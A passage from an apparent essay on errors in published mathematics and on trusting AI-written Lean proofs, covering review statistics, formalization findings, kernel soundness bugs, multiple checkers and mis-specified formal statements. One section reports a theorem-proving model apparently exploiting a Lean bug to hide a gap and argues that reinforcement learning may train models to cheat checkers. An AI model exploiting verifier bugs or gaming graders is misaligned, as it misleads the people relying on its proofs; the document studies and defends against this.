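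Leslie Lamport found a better source in the reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews papers after they are published. Bergman was one of the few reviewers who read the papers closely. Lamport went through all 84 of his reviews. He ignored typos and mistakes that were easy to correct, and counted an error only if the author had believed an incorrect statement in a proof or a result.

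Bergman had reported such an error in 28 of the 84 reviews, or a third. In 11 of them, 13% of the total, the result itself was incorrect. In the other 17, the proof had a serious error, though the result may well have been true. Lamport's first 51 reviews also contain a small example of what Voevodsky feared. Eight of them reported incorrect results, and two of those results were incorrect because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes.

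This is the most useful figure available for ordinary papers, but it is weak. All the papers were in Bergman's own area, ring theory. Lamport alone judged which mistakes were serious. He got the same total for the first 51 papers when he repeated the exercise about 25 years later, but classifying one borderline case as harmless helped the totals match. Even if the 84 papers had been a random sample, the share of false results could still be anywhere from about 7% to 22%. Bergman may also have missed errors.

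People also tend to misremember the result as being about incorrect theorems alone. Lamport himself told audiences for years that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologized and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The misquoted figure is about two and a half times the share of papers with incorrect theorems in his data.

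### Errors that AI systems find

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman could. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for objective mistakes in papers from leading AI venues. Human experts examined the 316 issues the model flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%), or more than four per paper. The model also missed some mistakes, so the true number could be higher. But the number of mistakes per paper does not show how many papers reach a wrong conclusion, and AI papers depend much less on long proofs than mathematics papers do.

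In mathematics, the harder job for a model is to judge how much a mistake matters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of open-source models, describes a test of how well models find issues in research mathematics papers, and notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos. This is understandable, because both can come down to a couple of symbols. A "<" where the author meant "≤" may be a misprint, or it may hide the one case in which the argument fails. An audit that counted every issue a model flagged would therefore produce an alarming number with little meaning.

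Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis was read this way in public. Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, since he was a graduate student at Stanford, and wrote its 940 pages without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months, and the plan was to spend another year polishing the text and showing it to more experts. Then Alpöge released his Lean proof, and on the same day, November 20, 2026, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Masullo's draft with the comment that it was "so far looking good". According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models.

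The mathematician John Baez collected the reports on his blog. According to a summary of them by the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press, 2026), a key calculation might be wrong, another step did not follow, and the part meant to give the final conclusion was still a placeholder, without the statement or proof of the central theorem. Masullo said that the draft was not fit to submit or circulate and that he knew it had many errors. Conrad told reporters that a major revision was under way.

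The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, had long doubted the claim. But in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) he did not take the AI analyses people sent him at face value, because ChatGPT "often makes serious objections to easily fixable errors".

No journal had accepted Masullo's draft, so it would be unfair to count it against refereeing. It is more useful as a contrast with the Lean proof released the same day. If the final theorem is missing from 940 pages of prose, nobody notices until someone turns to the right page and understands what should be there. In Lean, the same omission would show up in the theorem's list of axioms. Even after readers list their objections to a prose draft, people still have to argue about which ones matter.

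An AI system's objection carries more weight if it includes a counterexample. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard describes giving an AI-written exposition of some standard theory to a team that was building a checking tool. The next day the team told him that one claim in it was false and showed him an explicit counterexample. Buzzard had read the text and missed the mistake. Simpson also had a counterexample in 1998, but experts could dispute it for years, which is much harder to do with a formalized one.

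### What formalization has found

Since formalization skips no steps, it should reveal gaps that referees and readers have missed. Sébastien Gouëzel found one while formalizing a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur in Isabelle. The paper was about the Morse lemma: in a negatively curved space, such as the hyperbolic plane, any path that is never much longer than it needs to be must stay close to the shortest path. Shchur gave a sharp bound on how close, but one step in his proof did not work. The main theorem was still correct, and Gouëzel and Shchur repaired the proof together, publishing the corrected version in 2019 along with a formal proof.

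Something similar happened in 2024 in Buzzard's own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Two of his collaborators, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández, were working on divided powers, which give a meaning to expressions like xⁿ/n! where one cannot divide by n!. They found that the proof of a lemma in a paper from the 1960s was faulty. Crystalline cohomology, a large theory that number theorists use all the time, depends on that material. Nobody expected the theory to fail, because it had produced sensible results for decades, and Conrad soon pointed to a different, sound proof in a later book.

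These are again single cases, and people are more likely to write about a formalization that finds a gap than one that finds nothing. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Their team, which Buzzard leads, went through all 207 papers that the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026. They formalized the main theorem of 50 of these papers by hand, without the proofs, and compared each formal statement with the printed one.

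They list ten slips in the printed theorems, spread over nine papers, and call essentially all of them trivial. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials is false as printed for degree 2 and needs the condition n ≥ 3. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao left it implicit that a certain set is not empty. In another paper, the word "least" should have been "greatest". Taken literally, several of these theorems are false, and a proof assistant would reject them, but no specialist would have been misled. Reporting that nearly a fifth of *Annals* papers misstate their main theorem would therefore be accurate but give entirely the wrong impression.

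The team put the 50 statements online in August 2026 and invited people to submit formal proofs. By October 2, AI systems had proved 40 of them, so at least 80% of these theorems are true once the missing conditions are added. The other ten have not been proved in Lean, but that is not evidence that they are false. The result provides little evidence about gaps in the printed proofs, because a system that proves a theorem by another route avoids any faulty step in the original. The team also began with the statements that were easiest to formalize, so the 50 papers are not a random sample.

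### The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem has attracted more wrong proofs than almost any other statement. After a German foundation offered a prize in 1908, people submitted 621 incorrect attempts in the first year, according to Anthropic. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians began checking it intensively, and two months later a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and the 129-page proof appeared in May 1995. Human checking caught the mistake before publication, but few papers get months of checking by several experts.

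Claude formalized the theorem over 11 days in August 2026. An earlier attempt had failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together properly. The agents succeeded using a platform called Prove2Me, which maps theorem statements and their dependencies so that agents can see what to prove next. In a technical report, Anthropic says that people wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but contributed no mathematics. The agents followed a simplified account of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The finished proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and Comparator confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

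Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself and checked it for cheating. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which were harmless. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes him as saying that the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". Before this, he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right, and thought most number theorists were 100% sure.

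Buzzard was far more excited about the method. Claude had worked through thousands of pages of literature, and he told Anthropic that such techniques would lead to tools for "rooting out errors in the current mathematical corpus" and reduce the load on referees. But the Fermat run was not a survey of errors. If an agent found a gap in a source and worked around it, the finished code would look much the same as if the source had been correct. Readers would learn more about the state of the literature from a log of every such workaround than from another confirmation of a theorem that nobody doubted.

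### Famous theorems and ordinary papers

The four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem and a theorem that Peter Scholze had asked people to check in the Liquid Tensor Experiment all survived formalization. Defenders of refereeing can fairly say that mathematicians are very good at knowing which important results are true. Critics can point out that Kempe's proof failed, Wiles's first version had a serious gap and the Kepler proof needed new pages. Both are right, because the defenders are talking about whether theorems are true and the critics about whether written proofs are correct. Experts often have evidence for a theorem beyond its written proof. The theorem agrees with examples, its consequences make sense, and other people have reached parts of it by other routes, so a mistake in one step of the proof does little damage to that evidence.

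Ordinary papers get much less scrutiny after publication than famous theorems do. Hundreds of people may use a famous theorem, while a technical paper in ring theory may have no careful reader after the referee except someone like Bergman. Voevodsky's false theorem shows that even a well-known author's work may not be checked carefully. Ordinary papers matter more for the validator's dilemma because AI systems will mostly produce results that few people have time to study. Formal checking would improve on refereeing considerably if anything like 13% of published results are false, but only slightly if the true figure is below 1%.

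Even a low error rate may be too high for machine-written mathematics. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them completely correct. It concedes that published papers also have errors and gaps, but argues that such a system would be unusable even if it were more accurate, because a reader could not rely on any theorem without checking it. The system would produce 365 bad papers a year, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. OpenAI's October release also contained mistakes, and the company withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

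Formalizing a random sample of published papers would do much to settle the error rate. Researchers could draw 400 papers from all the refereed mathematics of a single year, have people write and review the formal statements, and instruct AI systems to follow each printed proof as closely as possible. The systems would record every departure from the text, and specialists could then sort these into misprints and repairable gaps. A theorem would count as false only if, after misprints were corrected, someone formally proved its negation. If 5% of the theorems were false, a sample of this size would give the rate to within about two percentage points. Papers that the AI systems failed to formalize would be counted separately, because the failure may be due to the system and not the paper.

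Cost no longer rules this out. The Next Web estimates that the Fermat run would have cost about $300,000 at list prices, and few papers need nearly as much background. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes) in three days using three personal subscriptions.

Writing the formal statements is a bigger obstacle. Browning and his team rated 74 of the 207 *Annals* papers at the top two levels of difficulty, where the theorem needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, and formalized none of those 74. They write that in symplectic geometry and several other large fields, it is often essentially impossible at present even to state the theorems in Lean. A survey done now would have to omit those fields, and nobody knows whether their papers contain more errors than the rest.

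## Whether the proof checker itself can be trusted

When people accept an AI-written proof without reading it, they rely on a checker, and checkers are programs with a history of bugs. In the Xena post on AI-written Lean code, Kevin Buzzard gives the sceptic's argument that a Lean check shows very little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may well have more, and AI systems cheat when cheating earns a reward. Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle. The sceptic's argument is strongest if a false proof that gets past one checker is likely to get past the others too.

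### A flaw in the logic or a mistake in the program

A kernel applies a fixed set of rules, and it can be wrong in two ways. The rules may contradict one another, so that even a program that follows them perfectly accepts false theorems, or the rules may be consistent but the program fails to apply one of them.

The two faults are equally serious. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can get a kernel to accept one false statement can get it to accept any statement. The usual way to demonstrate a soundness bug in Lean is to prove `False`, a built-in false statement.

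In 1901, Bertrand Russell found the most famous flaw in a logic. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Hales describes the two remedies that followed within the decade. Ernst Zermelo's axioms restrict which sets one can form, while type theory, which Lean uses, makes writing Russell's set a syntax error.

Lean's version of type theory could still contain an unnoticed contradiction. The best reassurance is a proof of relative consistency, which shows that one theory is consistent if another is. Benjamin Werner's translations between set theory and type theory, together with work by Mario Carneiro, show that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with an extra axiom is consistent. The axiom provides infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large to build from smaller ones by the usual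 operations. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so a correct Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof exists in the extended set theory.

These results are all conditional because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must therefore assume something that the logic itself cannot prove.

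*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's logic can prove the consistency of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, with no additional assumption except that every statement is either true or false. ZF therefore cannot prove Lean's logic consistent, because it could then also prove itself consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZF is contradictory. This makes absolute certainty impossible, but mathematicians who write proofs in prose also take the consistency of set theory for granted. Apart from the inaccessible cardinals, Lean's logic adds little to what they already assume.

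Programming mistakes have caused more trouble in practice. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a second checker for Lean, mentions that soundness bugs are periodically reported in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. Lean's designers chose simpler rules partly to avoid such bugs. During the life of Lean 3, the previous major version, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel. That record was encouraging, but how much it showed depended on how hard people had looked for bugs, and in 2026 AI systems made them much easier to look for.

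### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has turned up no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It did not use `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a copy of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and issued a corrected release the same day.

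The kernel had left out a check that Lean's logic requires on one part of a complicated kind of definition, so the bug was in the program rather than the logic. The fix added the check. Some users proposed removing the advanced feature that had let the bad definition reach the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could submit a bad proof in other ways, and the kernel must reject it however it arrives.

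Nanoda did make the missing check, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a corrected nanoda was available about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy that accepted the disproof was out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

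People found other bugs that summer. Lean's release notes (2026) for July 22 announced a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect people who used Comparator, the stricter tool for unreviewed proofs. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity.

Lean's notes for August 10 list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof, and a sixth fixes a possible soundness bug. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof pass Comparator if the user had not added an external checker. By September 14, Selsam had used OpenAI's internal models to find three more soundness bugs.

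All of these bugs required deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake in an ordinary Lean proof would be very unlikely to trigger one. The bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, such as AI systems.

### Paulson's criticism and de Moura's reply

One argument for storing proof terms, as Lean does, is that a second program can check them. Two days after the repair, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, replied that he was "not aware of a single instance" in which a second checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either.

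De Moura's August 1 postmortem reported that nanoda had caught all of the mistakes Selsam had found so far. Lean's September 14 notes report a more mixed result for the next three.

| Report | Mistake | How nanoda did |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Missing check behind the Collatz disproof | An outdated copy accepted the false proof, but the current version did not have either bug |
| August 1 | Six kernel mistakes, at least three of them soundness bugs | Caught all six |
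| September 14 | A kernel bug from which an AI agent built two false proofs | Caught both |
| September 14 | Another kernel bug | Accepted the false proof |
| September 14 | A bug in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs | Unaffected, because it does not use that runtime |

On July 30 Paulson had good reason to say that second checkers had no successes to show, but two days later this was out of date. The Collatz disproof was a poor example, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura was right about the bugs he described in August, but six weeks later nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited a bug in the official kernel. The August successes were also somewhat artificial because an AI search had already found the mistakes. Exposing a false proof that everyone believes is harder for a second checker.

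Paulson also argued that Lean's kernel does too much, and this criticism has held up better. In Isabelle and HOL Light, the kernel has only a few basic principles, and code outside the kernel builds recursive functions and complicated data types from them. A mistake in that code makes a proof fail rather than letting a false theorem through. Paulson admitted that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

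The Collatz bug was in the sort of code Paulson wanted to move out of the kernel. In August Breitner published a tool that constructs every definition of that sort from five basic types, and in September it caught the same two false proofs as nanoda. Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic the kernel must implement, which is partly what Paulson asked for.

Lean still stores proofs. Isabelle doesn't need to, because its programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem, a design Robin Milner invented about fifty years ago. But a second checker needs a stored proof to check. This matters when the proof comes from an AI company, and the people who checked the Riemann hypothesis proof relied on running several programs on one exported file. Paulson is right that such files are a burden, and de Moura concedes that the current approach to external checking does not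 scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### The arithmetic of several checkers

Slides from Lean (2026), dated June 4, before the Collatz episode, give the usual argument for several kernels, which is that a disagreement between them exposes bugs neither would catch alone. The argument looks very strong in numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker misses a given false proof with probability 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, two checkers both miss it with probability

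1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

and with three checkers the probability is 1 in a billion.

In practice, checkers share some of their mistakes. Carneiro's lean4lean had the Collatz bug because he had modelled that part on the official kernel. Nanoda is a separate program written in another language, yet it accepted one of the false proofs in September. If the second checker accepts one in ten of the false proofs that the first accepts, the chance that both miss an error is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if their mistakes were independent.

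A deliberate search is a much bigger problem. The calculation treats a false proof as a random draw. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, because an author who gets a sign wrong does not choose the error to suit the checkers. Someone who wants a false proof to pass can try many and keep one that works. Even if each attempt has only an independent 1-in-a-million chance of fooling both checkers, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is

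1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and with three million attempts it is about 95%.

A search guided by how the checkers work can succeed with far fewer attempts. According to Lean's July 28 notice, one false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in an external checker, as Kumar's had done. The search's success then depends on whether each checker has a usable bug, not on how often each misses random false proofs. If each checker independently has a 1 in 10 chance of having such a bug, and the bugs can be combined, a thorough search will defeat both 1 time in 100, which is ten thousand times the original estimate.

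More checkers still help, and the Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of 36. Keeping them up to date also helps, so the public web version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow nanoda's updates daily. But the 1-in-a-million figure applied only to accidents.

### Checkers that come with a proof

A proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem covers every possible input, including any an attacker would choose, so searching longer does not help the attacker. Carneiro has worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean, and *Lean4Lean* reports that the effort exposed one soundness bug. In the summer of 2026, his consistency proof did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found that bug when he reached those definitions.

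On July 30, while on leave from the Lean FRO, Breitner asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. It eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it. The tool that constructs complicated definitions from five basic types was a by-product of this work. He then turned to con-leche, a checker with a single proof that covers everything it could ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision, and de Moura announced on October 15 that Lean now comes with con-leche.

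The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each Lean expression as a set, and an object of a type becomes a member of the set for that type. For example, the set for 7 is a member of the set for `Nat`. A false statement such as 2 = 5 becomes the empty set. A proof of 2 = 5 would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one.

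Even with this guarantee, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. It also accepts all of Mathlib, so no theorem in the library passed only because of one of the summer's bugs.

Users still have to trust several things, including the consistency of the set theory in which the model is built and the official kernel. That kernel checked con-leche's proof, even though con-leche was written because of bugs in it. This is less circular than it sounds, because a kernel bug would matter only if the consistency proof relied on it, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Anyone who suspects that Claude exploited a bug on purpose can run other checkers on the proof.

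The proof covers con-leche's source code, but not the compiler that turns the code into a working program or the runtime that program uses. The third bug in September was of this kind. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and called the result con-ron. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

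The two programs can share the same logic because the consistency proof covers it. The proof doesn't cover their compilers and runtimes, including the code for very large numbers, but these differ between the two programs. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. Faulty hardware could still cause an error, but people can repeat the check on another machine.

Lean may soon have a third verified checker. In October de Moura expected work on lean4lean to finish within a few months. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI system had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it.

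### Whether AI systems exploit bugs unasked

Selsam deliberately used AI to look for bugs, but sceptics worry that a model will look for them when asked for a proof. On December 3, 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

The best evidence on the other side is older and involves a bug outside the kernel. Jiang (2025) started a discussion on the Lean community's forum, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about a new theorem-proving model from DeepSeek. Readers found an unproved gap in the model's proof of a benchmark inequality. Because of a bug in Lean, even `#print axioms` did not reveal the gap. Jason Rute called the proof a likely case of an AI agent "finding and exploiting a bug in Lean".

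Patrick Massot objected that "soundness bug" refers specifically to a bug in the kernel. Rute then dropped the word "soundness" but pointed out that a student could cheat on a Lean assignment in the same way if the teacher did not use an external checker.

This case does not contradict Breitner, who was writing about agents that try to exploit bugs. Nobody showed that DeepSeek's model had been looking for one. But a model can learn to exploit a bug without looking for one, since training can reinforce a trick that it found by chance.

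In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on a conjecture about AI and such bugs, with the loser to pay the winner's chosen charity. Max, who bet that the conjecture will come true, expects a great deal of money to go into reinforcement learning on theorem proving, where a program can grade every answer. He says this kind of training "consistently produces models that cheat".

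If he is right, training a model could become the kind of search that defeats several checkers at once, because a company may grade millions of attempted proofs in the process. The company could prevent this by rewarding a proof only after a verified checker such as con-leche has confirmed it and a comparison has shown that it proves the statement the model was given.

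## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Comparator and a verified checker can together establish that a model has proved exactly the statement it was given, but that statement may differ from the theorem mathematicians have in mind. In the comments under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader thought a miscoded statement was a more likely flaw in OpenAI's proof than a bug in Lean. Another warned that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized".

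### Four kinds of specification error

The simplest kind is a forgotten case, as in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the Xena post:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement allows a = b = c = 0. The error would block any proof, but if someone asked an AI system to disprove the statement, the system would succeed at once and Lean would accept the disproof. Forgotten cases are therefore most dangerous when the result is a counterexample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. Readers have some protection because they can look at the counterexample, and three zeros would reveal the mistake.

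Other errors come from the library's conventions, such as 1/0 = 0. In ordinary mathematics no real number has 0 as its reciprocal, but with Mathlib loaded, Lean accepts a proof that one does:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_is_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* has a subtler example. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every n equals n + 0. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation makes n equal to 0. If the text then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, Lean will prove the claim with r = 1, although the r in the text does not exist.

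A formal statement can also be a weaker variant of the intended problem. In 1996 Stefan Burr, Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li conjectured that, for certain sets of bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of those bases, even if 1 is excluded as a power. Erdős later repeated the question without saying clearly whether 1 was allowed, and it became number 124 on a website of his problems. Allowing 1 makes more sums possible. For example, 5 is 4 + 1, but it can't be made from 3, 4, 7, 9 and the larger powers alone. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the version that allows 1 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which found a short proof in Lean. The proof was valid and answered one reading of Erdős's question, but it did not settle the harder 1996 conjecture.

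The same thing happened with a far more famous problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. A million-dollar prize is offered for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of the official statements C and D, which allow an external force to act on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case.

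Charles Fefferman wrote the forced version into the prize rules in 2000, and OpenAI writes that it gave all the official variants to separate groups of agents. People had therefore given the system that version, although Howlett describes the result as a loophole that the language model found. A Lean statement could match Fefferman's wording exactly and still not express the question most specialists cared about.

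The most dangerous mistake is a definition that makes the claim trivial. Suppose someone means to define a prime as a number that is at least 2 and has no divisors except 1 and itself, but types "or" in place of "and". Every number from 2 upwards then counts as prime. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, becomes easy to prove, since n = 2 + (n − 2). The statement of the conjecture still looks correct, because the mistake is in the definition of a prime, which may be in another file.

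### How the reading grows with the definitions

One paper in the October release is a nearly ideal case for a reader checking the formal statement. It proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November. According to Leech and colleagues, the statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake.

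Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that "the building blocks are still missing in Lean" for many areas of mathematics. Anyone who states a theorem in such an area has to write the missing definitions, and readers must then check those definitions as well as the theorem statement.

A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements, relied on over 10,000 lines of new code. The conjecture concerns cohomology classes, algebraic labels that record how shapes sit inside a larger space. The cycle class map assigns a label to each shape defined by polynomial equations, and the conjecture is about which labels come from those shapes. The new code was needed because Mathlib did not have this map in November 2026. A mistake in that code could make the statement express a different conjecture, and there was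 no proof to give indirect evidence that the statement was right.

The statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups takes only five lines, but the file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files of Tau Ceti. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, roughly 2% of the imported lines. They include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, most of which were not in Mathlib and which no one was known to have checked carefully.

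### When a proof is evidence for its own statement

A successful proof, such as Axiom's, is evidence against errors that make a formal statement false, but not against errors that make it easier to prove. How reassuring the proof is depends on how common the easier statements are and how hard the correct ones are to prove. Suppose that out of 100 formal statements, 90 are correct, five have an error that makes them false, and five have an error that makes them trivial. A system that can prove every true statement will prove 95 of them. Five of those 95, or about 5%, are wrong, so a successful proof roughly halves the chance of an error.

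Now suppose the problems are so hard that the system proves only a tenth of the correct statements. It proves nine of those and all five trivial ones, so 5 of the 14 statements it proves, or 36%, are wrong. A statement is therefore more likely to be wrong if the system has proved it, because a badly stated problem is easier to solve than a famous open one.

These proportions are invented, but the success rate is realistic. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. The danger there is smaller than in the example because the results also came with written papers, and a specialist reading one would usually notice that a hard problem had become trivial. A long proof is also reassuring, since a system is unlikely to write hundreds of thousands of lines when ten would do, though it might if it overlooked the shortcut. A sensible precaution is to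 ask a second system to look for a suspiciously short proof of the same statement.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October 6 release is the largest set of AI-written results on which mathematicians could test these ideas. Reports differ on how much of it has a Lean proof, and several of the published numbers count different things. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 42%, while Buzzard gives about 45%.

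| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | manuscripts released on October 6 | Retraction Watch |
| 372 | problems the manuscripts address | Retraction Watch |
| 719 | manuscripts left after three withdrawals | Signal Desk |
| 300 (42% of 719) | main results with a Lean formalization, according to OpenAI | Signal Desk |
| about 45% of 722 | papers with at least some Lean code | Xena |
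| 290 | theorems with Lean code | Xena |
| about 38 of the 290 | theorems whose code does not state the paper's main result | Xena |

The difference between 42% and 45% is probably due to papers with only partial formalizations. It is less clear how 300 main results fit with 290 theorems, of which only about 252 have code that states the main result. The two figures are a month apart and may use different units, since several papers can address one problem. The share with a formal statement of the main theorem also depends on the unit. It is about 35% of manuscripts if each of the 252 theorems belongs to a separate manuscript, or 68% of problems if each belongs to a separate problem.

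The 38 are not strictly specification errors. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were incomplete. A reader who sees "Lean code available" beside a theorem could still easily be misled.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Retraction Watch reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof assistant would have rejected that step. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned that some of its unformalized results might contain errors. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. They wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

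### Does the Navier–Stokes code follow the written proof?

Even when the main statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalization. In one, the theorem already has a correct formal statement, and the AI system can produce any proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the other, the system must translate the whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments, without changing their meaning.

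Succeeding at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct. The three mathematicians gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

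Systems that translate written proofs into Lean revise their code until Lean accepts it, but Lean does not compare the code with the text. If the written argument has a mistake, a system can finish only by departing from it. A system may also depart from a correct argument because a different one is easier to formalize.

Bastounis and his colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. In Lemma 8.6, the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each pair k of whole numbers. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper, while the code uses a fourth power. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so both proofs work, but the paper's bound is stronger because it needs one fewer derivative.

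The other departure is in the bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow's size, while the Lean version also depends on how quickly the flow varies from place to place. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about certain operators, whereas the Lean proof uses a special case that is much easier to prove. This choice is understandable, because a formal proof cannot simply cite the literature.

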